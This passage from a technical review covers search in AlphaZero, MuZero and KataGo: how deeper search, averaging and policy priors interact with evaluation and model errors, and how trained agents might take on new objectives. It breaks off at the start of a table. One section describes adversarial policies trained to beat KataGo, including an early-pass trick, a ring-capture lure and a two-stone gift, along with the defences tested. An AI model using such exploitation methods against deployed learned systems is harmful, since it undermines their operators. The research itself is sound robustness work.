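Real chess programs have mostly gained from searching deeper, and depth was a key reason IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The main difference is that neighboring positions in chess resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves, so the search mostly looks at positions that are easy to judge. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's review, Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the problem is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions and an evaluation that can take only a few values. They found it in some parts of chess but did not find it to be widespread in real games.

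Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether MCTS can have the same problem. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move gives it up with probability γ. They generated 500 games, 50 moves deep, for each setting. To make the evaluation errors realistic, they drew the scores from Stockfish's ratings of won and lost chess positions. They ran UCT, the version of MCTS without a policy prior, with 10 to 100,000 simulations. When γ was 1, larger searches chose worse moves at every setting they tried. At 0.9 this happened mostly when positions had many moves and exploration was heavy, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

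Averaging causes part of this, and it can do so even when every evaluation is correct. Take a game with two moves per position and γ = 1, and suppose the search explores all branches evenly. The share of positions that the searching player can win depends less and less on the first move:

| Moves ahead | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
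| 6 | 69% | 66% |

As the search deepens, the average scores of the two moves become almost equal, and the search can no longer distinguish them. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens if the exploration constant is large enough. For 1,000 simulations, their proof requires a constant of about 8,500, far larger than anyone would use, but they observed the effect in experiments at much lower values.

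Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated γ for real chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches in place of perfect play. It was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions, so chess has many positions in which almost every move is a mistake. Later in the game, γ was near either 0 or 1 in most positions. They did not test MCTS on chess itself, and AlphaZero's prior makes its search spread much less evenly across moves than the search in the table.

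### Averaging and the policy prior

In their AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations makes search less vulnerable to their errors. A neural network can represent more complicated judgments than a traditional chess evaluation, but it may also make odd errors in particular positions. Minimax passes the largest of these errors up to the current position, while MCTS averages over a whole subtree, so the errors tend to cancel out. If 100 leaves have independent errors of size σ, their average has an error of 0.1σ, whereas the highest-rated of 100 equally good moves is overrated by about 2.5σ. This comparison slightly overstates minimax's disadvantage, because the opponent's choices favor underestimates, which partly offset the player's overestimates.

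Averaging can also hide a strong reply, because if one reply out of thirty refutes a move, an even average over the replies barely reflects it. This problem hurt earlier chess programs that used traditional MCTS, which were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still recommends alpha-beta with a heuristic evaluation over traditional MCTS for chess, checkers and Othello. PUCT reduces the problem by concentrating the search on the best replies, but this moves AlphaZero's average towards the minimax score and makes it more sensitive to individual errors again.

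The policy prior also protects the search from overrated moves by limiting how many moves it tries. Suppose the prior gives 99.9% to a move worth 0.2 and 0.1% to a bad move that the value function rates at 0.5. With AlphaZero's rule, an exploration constant of 1.5 and fixed values, a search of 800 simulations stops before trying the bad move and plays the good one. A longer search first tries the bad move after about 20,000 simulations. It then sends every further simulation there, and after about 40,000 it plays the bad move. In this example, more search makes the decision worse, unless the simulations go deep enough to reveal why the move is bad.

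The prior can provide this protection because it is sometimes right where the value function is wrong. AlphaZero's loss does not require the two to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* measured the disagreement by comparing the search's move probabilities with those from a one-move lookahead that uses only the value function. The paper concluded that search can hide faults in the network, since 25 simulations per move were enough for AlphaZero to play tic-tac-toe optimally.

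To find more of these faults, the researchers made AlphaZero play the move that its search rated least likely, and collected the endgame positions that its value function misjudged. In 100,000 games they found 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, where the maximum of 4 means predicting a certain loss in a won position. These averages are high partly because the researchers kept only errors above 1. They then changed the training so that AlphaZero sometimes chose moves by value alone and also learned from rotated, mirrored or color-swapped positions that its value function rated inconsistently. This cut the average errors in the same positions to 1.20 and 1.29. These games are all small enough for a computer to solve, and a short search can often reach the end of them, so search probably hides fewer faults in chess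 or Go.

### Errors that a whole branch shares

Averaging only removes errors that are independent of each other. If the errors at any two leaves have a correlation of r, the average over n leaves has an error of

σ · √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each evaluation's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation r, the average error over 800 simulations has a standard deviation of about 0.035σ when r = 0. When r = 0.25 it is 0.5σ, and a hundred times more simulations would hardly change it. An error that affects all the moves equally does little harm because it doesn't change their order. Errors do more damage when most of the positions after one move share them and the positions after the other moves don't, as with the chess fortress. A value function trained for a different objective would make many errors of this kind.

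The best evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu developed along AlphaZero's lines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by AlphaZero's method but played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

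Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the raw network by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained a second adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lost to human amateurs, so it did not win by being good at Go in general. The researchers tested it against the same KataGo network, without the passing rule, at several search sizes:

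| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search corrects the evaluation here, but extremely slowly. KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations, but it still lost most of its games with ten million, about 2,400 times as many. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and could be wrong by more than ten points.

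KataGo's predictions help to explain this. For most of a typical lost game, it predicted a win with over 99% confidence, and it often began to predict a loss only one move before the adversary captured the ring. This is what one would expect if the network misjudged the ring at almost every leaf, as in the fortress example, and the search could find the mistake only by reaching the capture.

Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move.

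### Training KataGo against the attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo network. It learned to use a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations, and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

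Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small local areas, with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

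| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official network, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Official network, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official network, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attack | 512 | 81% |
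| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Search corrects some of KataGo's errors much faster than others. Against the separate attack on the program with nine rounds of training, eight times as many simulations cut the adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back. This attack also weakened as KataGo searched more, but some ring attacks still won about half of their games against 65,536 simulations. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, suggested that the gift attack and the separate ring attack delay the damage just long enough that the network fails to detect it. A deeper search would correct errors of that kind.

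Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the transformer had it too. When both players use the same network and it rates a ring as safe, neither has much reason to attack the ring, so the results never correct the rating. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that an agent can overfit when it trains only against its current self. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, or finding new attacks with less computation so that KataGo can train on many more of them. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

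In 2026 KataGo's developers released transformer networks, which *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes as significantly stronger. The attacks above do not cover these networks, but the experiment with a transformer gives little reason to expect that the change alone will remove the weakness. In July 2026 KataGo lost a three-game match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, enough for about 26,000 variations according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The result is therefore little evidence of how KataGo would do against an attack designed to exploit its errors.

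### KataGo against an exact solver

Errors also occur when nobody is trying to provoke them. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. These endgames consist of small separate battles, and the main test positions were 22 puzzles that White can win by half a point with perfect play. The researchers also used a modified version of each puzzle and two larger sets of mostly easier positions. They counted how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs:

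| Test set | Strong raw network | Strong network with 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 positions from simplified versions of one puzzle | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A short search helped on every set of puzzles. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of simulations ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The strong network improved at first and then got worse, while a much weaker network kept improving but solved only about 60% of the puzzles. The strong network's decline is weak evidence on its own, because one puzzle in a set of 22 changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna and Müller think chance decided several of the answers.

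Individual puzzles show more clearly how a longer search can do harm, because the solver proves which moves win. In one, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 simulations and later switched to a losing one. It estimated a high chance of winning for both, so it had no reliable way to choose between them. In another, the search increasingly favored the only winning move and then turned away from it, and after 25,600 simulations KataGo was spending almost all of its search on a losing move. Husna and Müller attribute many of the mistakes to long corridors where the available moves have similar values and the network has not learned to rank them. The search then has to choose between moves whose values differ by less than the network's errors, as in the optimizer's curse.

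KataGo also played out the endgames against the solver with 500 simulations per move. It kept its win in 90.8% of the games from the perfectly played positions and in every game from the simplified puzzle. Earlier researchers had seen both effects in chess when they compared Leela with databases of perfect endgame play. More search usually found more of the best moves, but in some positions a small search replaced the raw network's correct move with a mistake.

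## What happens when the search runs on a learned model that is inaccurate?

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the exact rules, so it can be wrong about what a move leads to as well as how good the outcome is.

### How errors grow and attract the search

MuZero's dynamics function g takes its own output as its next input, so it passes on any error it has made. Suppose each step adds a new error of size e and multiplies the inherited error by a factor L. After k imagined steps, the hidden state is wrong by

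ε_k = e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

If each step of the model adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2, the total error is 0.07 after five steps and 0.72 after fifteen. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 instead, the total never reaches 0.1. MuZero scales its hidden states to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how large the error can get, but a predicted state with an error of 0.72 on that scale would hold little information about the true state.

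Training checks the model's predictions over only five steps, but searches go deeper. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports an average tree depth of about 15 moves with 400 simulations in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and about 30 with more than 10,000 simulations.

The search explores a move more when the model overestimates its value than when the model underestimates it. If the model wrongly predicts that a move wins points, the move's Q rises, PUCT gives it more simulations, and much of the tree ends up depending on the mistake. An error in the other direction can make the search miss a good option, but the search then drops the move, so little of the tree depends on that error. The chosen move therefore tends to be one whose value the model overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse.

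Searching deeper also helps MuZero less than it helps AlphaZero. When AlphaZero searches further into an overrated branch, it may reach a real position that exposes the mistake. MuZero computes every later state in the branch from the earlier faulty state. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) points out that where the model is inaccurate, the search can lead to arbitrarily bad actions in the real environment.

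Real play corrects some of these errors. When the agent plays an overrated move, it gets the real reward, and training then adjusts the model. Errors about actions the agent seldom takes are the most likely to survive.

### MuZero's model outside familiar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used a different random seed for each agent and saved its weights at several points in training.

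The test of each model compared the discounted sum of rewards that the real environment gives for a sequence of actions from a given state with the model's prediction of that sum. The comparison doesn't use the value function, so it measures only the model's own errors.

They first measured the error on the agent's own behavior. It was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, up to the limit used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

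They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, less likely sequences had larger errors. The pattern seemed to get stronger with more training, perhaps because the agent's behavior became less varied.

He and colleagues also used models from one point in an agent's training to evaluate its policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A deeper search in such a model would not find the better policy, because the model doesn't predict that it is good. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

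To see how these errors affect planning, the researchers ran MCTS in the learned model and scored each leaf by playing randomly from it inside the model, instead of using the value function. One version of the search used the agent's policy prior, and the other, which they call free search, gave every action the same prior. They also ran both versions on the true rules for comparison.

| Task | Free search in the learned model | Search in the learned model with the policy prior |
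|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree after some training, but far less well than on the true rules | Beat the raw prior, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the raw prior, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but did not beat the raw prior |

Even where search guided by the prior helped, it helped much less in the learned model than on the true rules. Running more simulations in the learned model did little to close the gap between free search and guided search.

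He and colleagues conclude that the prior in MuZero speeds up the search and also keeps it on action sequences that the agent often plays, which the model predicts best. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found smaller prediction errors in simulations guided by the prior than in free search. They also speculate that the learned model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it plan.

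The experiment is a harsh test of the model. Random play consists largely of actions that the agent would not choose, and it continued for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 32 in Breakout and 128 in Lunar Lander, well beyond the horizons used in training. MuZero's normal search stops at the leaf and uses the value function, so the failures in the table don't show how it would perform if only its prior were removed. He and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to other methods, especially those that train the model with additional losses, as EfficientZero does. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander are also much smaller problems than Go.

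Still, the results suggest that retargeting the search to a new objective would be difficult. The new objective will often call for actions that the old agent rarely took, where its model is least accurate. The policy prior would steer the search away from those errors, but only by favoring moves that served the old objective.

### More search in Go and in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues found much less trouble in Go. They trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and then gave the finished agent up to 10 seconds per move. It kept getting stronger, and at these longer thinking times it matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. In Atari, where they trained with 50 simulations per move, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and eventually fell a little. They suggest that the model may be less accurate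 in Atari than in Go.

The Go result is compatible with the failures that He and colleagues found if a search can tolerate an inaccurate model only when the errors stay small in the branches it visits and partly cancel out. In the Go experiment, MuZero's prior kept the search in familiar branches, and its value function meant it did not need long sequences of imagined moves.

Guei and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed recognisable over long predicted sequences, although some stones were blurred or misplaced after 20 steps. In the Atari games, the decoded screens drifted away from the real ones once the model predicted more than the five steps used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball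 in Pong blurred or disappeared.

The researchers also compared the values of imagined states with the values of the corresponding real states. In Go, the error of a single value grew with the number of imagined steps, but averages over 15 or 30 successive states were much more accurate because some values were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no noticeable difference because the model's errors were consistently in the same direction. Those errors stayed within a limited range, as in Gomoku.

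MuZero's tree can contain impossible positions, such as ones with two stones on one point or moves played after the game has ended. Guei and colleagues found that in Gomoku the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, so these branches did little harm.

They argue from these results that planning corrects the model's errors. If a leaf's estimated value equals the true value plus an error, and the average error shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate, the search will still settle on the best move. But they assume that the average error shrinks to zero, based on averages measured along moves from real games. He and colleagues found the largest errors on sequences that the agent rarely plays, and these errors might not average out.

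Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations. More search made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku, and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already got the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

The flat result in Pong shows that a plateau is weak evidence of a bad model, because search may stop helping when the agent has little left to gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari agents already played well from the policy prior alone. A drop in scores is harder to explain this way. In Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman experiment, very long searches lowered scores with the learned model but not with a perfect simulator, so the model was at least part of the problem.

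### Making imagined states match observed ones

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined how far the hidden states that g predicts differ from those that the representation function h computes from real observations, since MuZero's loss doesn't require the two to match. They tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with hidden states of only four or eight numbers, which they could project into three dimensions and plot.

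The hidden states formed a stretched and folded version of the car's real positions and speeds, although nobody had trained the network to reproduce them. States that the car could easily move between lay close together. But when the researchers traced one successful run twice, once by applying h to each real observation and once by applying g repeatedly, starting from the first hidden state, the two paths separated and often occupied different regions.

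MuZero's network may represent the same situation in two unrelated ways, one when it observes the situation and another when it imagines it, and what it learns about one may not help with the other. Its predictions can still be accurate, because training also fits the values, rewards and policies at the imagined states.

De Vries and colleagues tried adding two losses to MuZero's training. A consistency loss, as in EfficientZero, pulls g's states towards h's, and a decoder loss penalises errors in reconstructing the real observation. Neither helped in Cart Pole, which MuZero solved in roughly 75% of runs. AlphaZero, which had a perfect model, solved it consistently. In Mountain Car both losses made MuZero learn faster, especially the consistency loss, although all versions eventually reached the same score. The researchers think such losses help most when rewards are rare, because the model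 then learns little from the rewards.

In another test, the Mountain Car agents saw the real state only once every so many steps. All of them solved the task when they saw it every ten steps. One agent trained with the consistency loss could go 200 steps without a real observation, though this result comes from a single training run. The models stayed usable far beyond the length of their training sequences, at least in a simple task and along the agent's usual route.

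Later results with these losses are mixed. EfficientZero did well with a consistency loss. But Guei and colleagues found no clear trend in playing strength in Go or Breakout when they varied the strength of the decoder loss and switched the consistency loss on and off. In Breakout, the consistency loss made the decoded screens much clearer without a comparable gain in score.

### Uncertainty-aware search

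Other researchers leave the model as it is and change how the search treats doubtful predictions. Oren and colleagues attach a variance to each predicted reward and value, which is larger for situations unlike those in the training data. The search passes the variances up the tree together with the values. For each simulation, the variance of the total from step k onwards is

Var_k = Var(reward) + γ² · Var_(k+1)

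where γ is the discount. The search then selects moves by Q + β·σ in place of Q, where σ is the average standard deviation of the simulations through that move and β is a number that the programmer chooses.

Suppose one move has an estimated value of 0.6 with σ = 0.4, and another has 0.5 with σ = 0.1. With β = 1 the scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the search favors the uncertain move. This helps in training, because the agent tries moves where its model is untested and learns from the real results. With β = −1 the scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the search favors the safer move. A negative β therefore counteracts the search's tendency to favor overrated branches.

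The experiments tested only the optimistic version. In Deep Sea, an agent moves down a grid towards a single reward in the far corner, and small penalties discourage the correct route. The ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero agents were practically unable to solve it, but the uncertainty-aware agents succeeded with far less experience than agents that estimated uncertainty without search. An uncertainty-aware AlphaZero also learned to write a short program in a one-instruction programming language from far fewer attempts than the ordinary version. Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for training targets and for learning from recorded data, but these results don't show how well a negative β would protect a search from model errors.

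Engineers face the same problem when a simulator only roughly matches a physical machine. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, to guide which tree branches the search selects and expands. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) treat rewards and the effects of actions as uncertain. They prove that their search's estimate at the current position converges at a rate of 1/√n in the number of simulations n, comparable to standard MCTS. They also report that the search performs robustly when the simulator and the real environment differ.

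The most direct evidence for pessimism comes from simulated robots. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two agents with similar designs and similarly accurate learned models. TD-MPC2 normally samples many short sequences of actions, scores them with its model and value function, and acts on the best ones. MR.Q normally acts without any search. The same search helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks in a standard benchmark but consistently hurt MR.Q, so model accuracy did not determine whether search helped.

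Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function. It learns to evaluate the policy network's actions, but the search picks different ones, which the value function tends to overrate. They therefore train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions, so taking the minimum lowers those scores most. With this change and a single set of hyperparameters, search improved on the best previous methods, both those with learned models and those without, across more than 50 tasks.

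They also show that a search without guidance can fail even with a perfect model. In their example, only one of ten actions at each step leads towards the reward, and the others end any chance of getting it. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if it looks three steps ahead, but only about a one in ten million chance if it looks ten steps ahead. MCTS doesn't sample blindly like this, but the example helps to explain why a policy prior matters even when the model makes no mistakes. Chang and colleagues' remedy corrects the value function but not the errors in the dynamics. Their searches looked only three steps ahead, so those errors had few steps in which to build up.

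## Can a trained agent be given a new objective without retraining?

The agents discussed so far played for the objective they were trained on, and even then a bad prior or a misjudged position could mislead the search. A new objective makes both problems worse, because the prior, the value function and, in MuZero, the model were all learned from play aimed at the old one. A programmer can still edit parts of the program without retraining, and how much skill the agent keeps depends on which part changes.

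### The three-move example with the values reversed

In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0, 0.4 and −0.2. If the new objective is the opposite of the old one, the values become 0, −0.4 and 0.2, so C is now the best move, but the priors stay the same. The bonus is still 1.5 · P · √(1 + total visits) / (1 + visits), and unvisited moves still have a Q of 0.

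| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A (tie) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | A | 3, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | A | 4, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.37 | A | 5, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | A (tie) | 6, 1, 0 |
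| 8 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | C | 6, 1, 1 |

After six simulations the best move has no visits. Once C gets its first visit, the search has the right value for it, but A's high prior keeps drawing simulations. The visits are 10, 2 and 4 after 16 simulations, and 18, 3 and 11 after 32. C can overtake A only when its advantage in value, 0.2, outweighs A's advantage in bonus. If both moves have n visits, A's advantage is

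1.5 · (0.6 − 0.1) · √(1 + total visits) / (1 + n)

After 63 simulations, A and C have 29 visits each and B has 5, so this comes to 0.75 × 8 / 30 = 0.2. C stays in the lead from the 66th simulation on. With equal priors, C would have led after four simulations.

A search of 800 simulations would still choose C, giving it about 82% of the visits, so the old prior does little lasting harm here. It does more harm when the values are closer or the prior is more lopsided. If C were worth 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would need about 250 simulations to take the lead. If the prior gave A 99.9% and C 0.1%, C would not get its first visit until about the thousandth simulation, and AlphaZero ran fewer than that per move in training. The same mechanism protected the search from an overrated move when the prior was right.

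### Editing one part at a time

The smallest edit changes only the score of finished games, so that a draw counts as −1 instead of 0 for a player who must win. This keeps everything the agent has learned, but it has almost no effect for most of the game because few simulations reach a finished game. If 8 of the 800 simulations do, and all 8 pass through a move with 400 visits, the edit lowers that move's average by at most 8/400, or 0.02. Near the end of the game, where many simulations finish, the new score begins to affect which moves are chosen. The program would therefore play for a comfortable draw until the endgame and start trying to win when few winning chances were left. This edit isn't possible in MuZero because its search has no rule for finished games.

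A network that predicts wins, draws and losses separately, as Braun's does, would make this change much easier. The programmer could score each leaf as the probability of a win minus the probabilities of a draw and a loss. The two positions in the earlier must-win example, which the value function rated equally at 0.2, would score −0.6 and +0.2, so the search would prefer the one with the higher chance of a win. But the probabilities would still describe players who are content with a draw, so they would be somewhat inaccurate for the new objective.

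Negating the value function v would give the expected result under reversed scoring if both players kept playing exactly as before, but players with a reversed objective would play differently. In a version of chess where a player wins by getting checkmated, a search using −v would favor giving away the queen, because a player without a queen usually loses at normal chess. But a queen may be an asset in the new game. In chess problems called selfmates, White must force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and usually needs a strong army to do it. The negated function would probably have the wrong sign in many such positions. If the opponent still wants to win normally, losing is easy and −v is a good guide, but the search can no longer treat the two players' objectives as opposites.

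A programmer could replace the value function and keep the rules, the search and the prior. If the new objective is to finish with as many pawns as possible, the programmer could score each leaf by counting the pawns on the board. The count is exact for that position but, unlike a value function, doesn't estimate what will happen later. The search would account for a pawn lost within its tree but miss one that will be lost twenty moves further on. The programmer could instead train a new value function on the stored self-play games, using the number of pawns left at the end of each as the target. This needs no new games, but it still involves some retraining, and the new function would estimate how many pawns survive when both players are trying to win.

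Giving every legal move the same prior probability stops the old objective from influencing which moves the search explores, but it also removes the guidance that kept the tree narrow. With 35 legal moves per position, there are 1,225 positions two plies ahead, so 800 simulations could not visit them all once. Removing the prior does more harm in MuZero, where He and colleagues found that the prior also keeps the search where the learned model is accurate.

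No published work seems to measure how much strength AlphaZero or MuZero would keep after any of these edits. The nearest experiments are in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021), which moved whole AlphaZero-style networks between games that differed in their victory conditions, among other things. Some of the networks worked without further training.

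### Using an old evaluation for a different aim

An existing value function can serve a new objective directly if that objective depends only on the function's output. In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) used evaluations trained for winning to play balanced games, in which the program challenges a weaker opponent without beating them heavily. They changed only the rule for choosing among positions in Unbounded Minimax, a search that extends the most promising line first and, unlike AlphaZero's, has no policy prior.

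The first version always moved to the position whose value was closest to zero. The second moved to the position with the smallest positive value, or the least negative value if none was positive. Both assumed that the opponent would play to win.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave trained 40 evaluation functions for each of seven games, including chess and Xiangqi (Chinese chess). They gave the program under test the 20 strongest and its opponents the 20 weakest, which they weakened further by using versions from earlier in training. The program had 20 seconds per move and its opponents had one. The table gives the average result over the seven games, which is 100 if the program always wins, 0 if wins and losses balance, and −100 if it always loses.

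| Rule for choosing moves | Average result | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play to win | 92.68 | 94.77% | 3.14% | 2.09% |
| Value closest to zero | −68.95 | 1.19% | 30.05% | 69.45% |
| Smallest positive value | −2.96 | 21.45% | 54.14% | 24.41% |

The first version lost more than two thirds of its games against opponents it could easily have beaten. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect it moved too often into slightly losing positions, which gave the weaker player many chances to win. A second version, with a small change to the rule, nearly balanced the games without any retraining. Against very weak opponents, though, it still averaged 37.95, compared with 100 for the version that played to win. Because it avoided large advantages, it could also pass up a certain win for a position that only looked slightly better than equal. When Cohen-Solal and Cazenave made it take every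 proven win, its average rose to 9.82.

This does retarget the program, but to a closely related objective. Winning and balancing use the same evaluation scale and differ only in which point on it is best. The program could not use this kind of evaluation to identify the positions that keep the most pawns or lead to the most entertaining game.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also describe AlphaDDA, which adapts AlphaZero to weaker opponents. Its most successful version raises or lowers its playing strength by changing the number of simulations according to the estimated value of the game so far. It needs a lot of tuning and many matches against players of the intended level.

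The prior can also encode part of the objective. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that were strong but played like people. They ran MCTS with networks trained on human games, so the prior both suggested good moves and served as a target to stay close to. The search reproduces the prior when the exploration constant c is very large, and follows only the values when c is near zero.

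In chess, a network trained on players rated about 1900 correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves without search. With 50 simulations per move, its accuracy rose to 54.3% at c = 2 and fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5. A Go network trained on professional games scored 57.8% without search, 58.5% at c = 2 and 57.1% at c = 0.5. At some settings, the network with search won over 90% of its games against the raw network and also predicted human moves better. Programmers can therefore change the balance between winning and matching human moves by adjusting c, provided a network has already been trained for each aim.

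Lowering c would also weaken the influence of an unwanted prior. In the reversed example, reducing it from 1.5 to 0.5 would put C in the lead by the 14th simulation instead of the 66th. But C's first visit would come no earlier, because the lower constant shrinks every bonus by the same factor and A and C both start with a Q of 0.

### Coins whose color never mattered

AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, so its search always has any information needed to evaluate a new objective. MuZero's search has only the information in its hidden states. For example, in a grid where an agent collects red and blue coins worth +1 each, the value of any policy depends on the positions of the agent and the coins, not on the coins' colors.

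In their work on proper value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues prove that if one part of the state never affects the value of any policy, a model can predict anything about that part without affecting planning. A model of the coin grid could predict that every coin turns blue as soon as the agent moves, and all of its values would still be correct.

Now suppose that red coins are worth +1 and blue ones −1, and the agent stands between a red coin on its left and a blue one on its right, so it should go left. A search in this model would predict −1 for either coin and avoid both. The programmer might add a new reward function that reads the hidden states, but it couldn't distinguish the coins by color if those states leave the colors out. Retraining the network could recover the colors, since the screen still shows them.

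The result shows only that MuZero's loss would not correct a model that discarded such details, not that MuZero discards them. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence that it does. They trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of two games. In Chaser, where the player moves through a maze, the current hidden state held the character's precise position, but the states predicted for later moves did not. A version of MuZero with an extra loss for reconstructing the screen kept track of the position over several steps. MuZero therefore lost even detail that presumably mattered for its own objective.

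### Transfer to tasks with new rewards

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. They trained agents from camera images for 50 million steps on either 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on new tasks before and after fine-tuning on those tasks for 10 million steps. The baseline was a Q-learning agent with MuZero's network design but no model or search. The table shows success rates.

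| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
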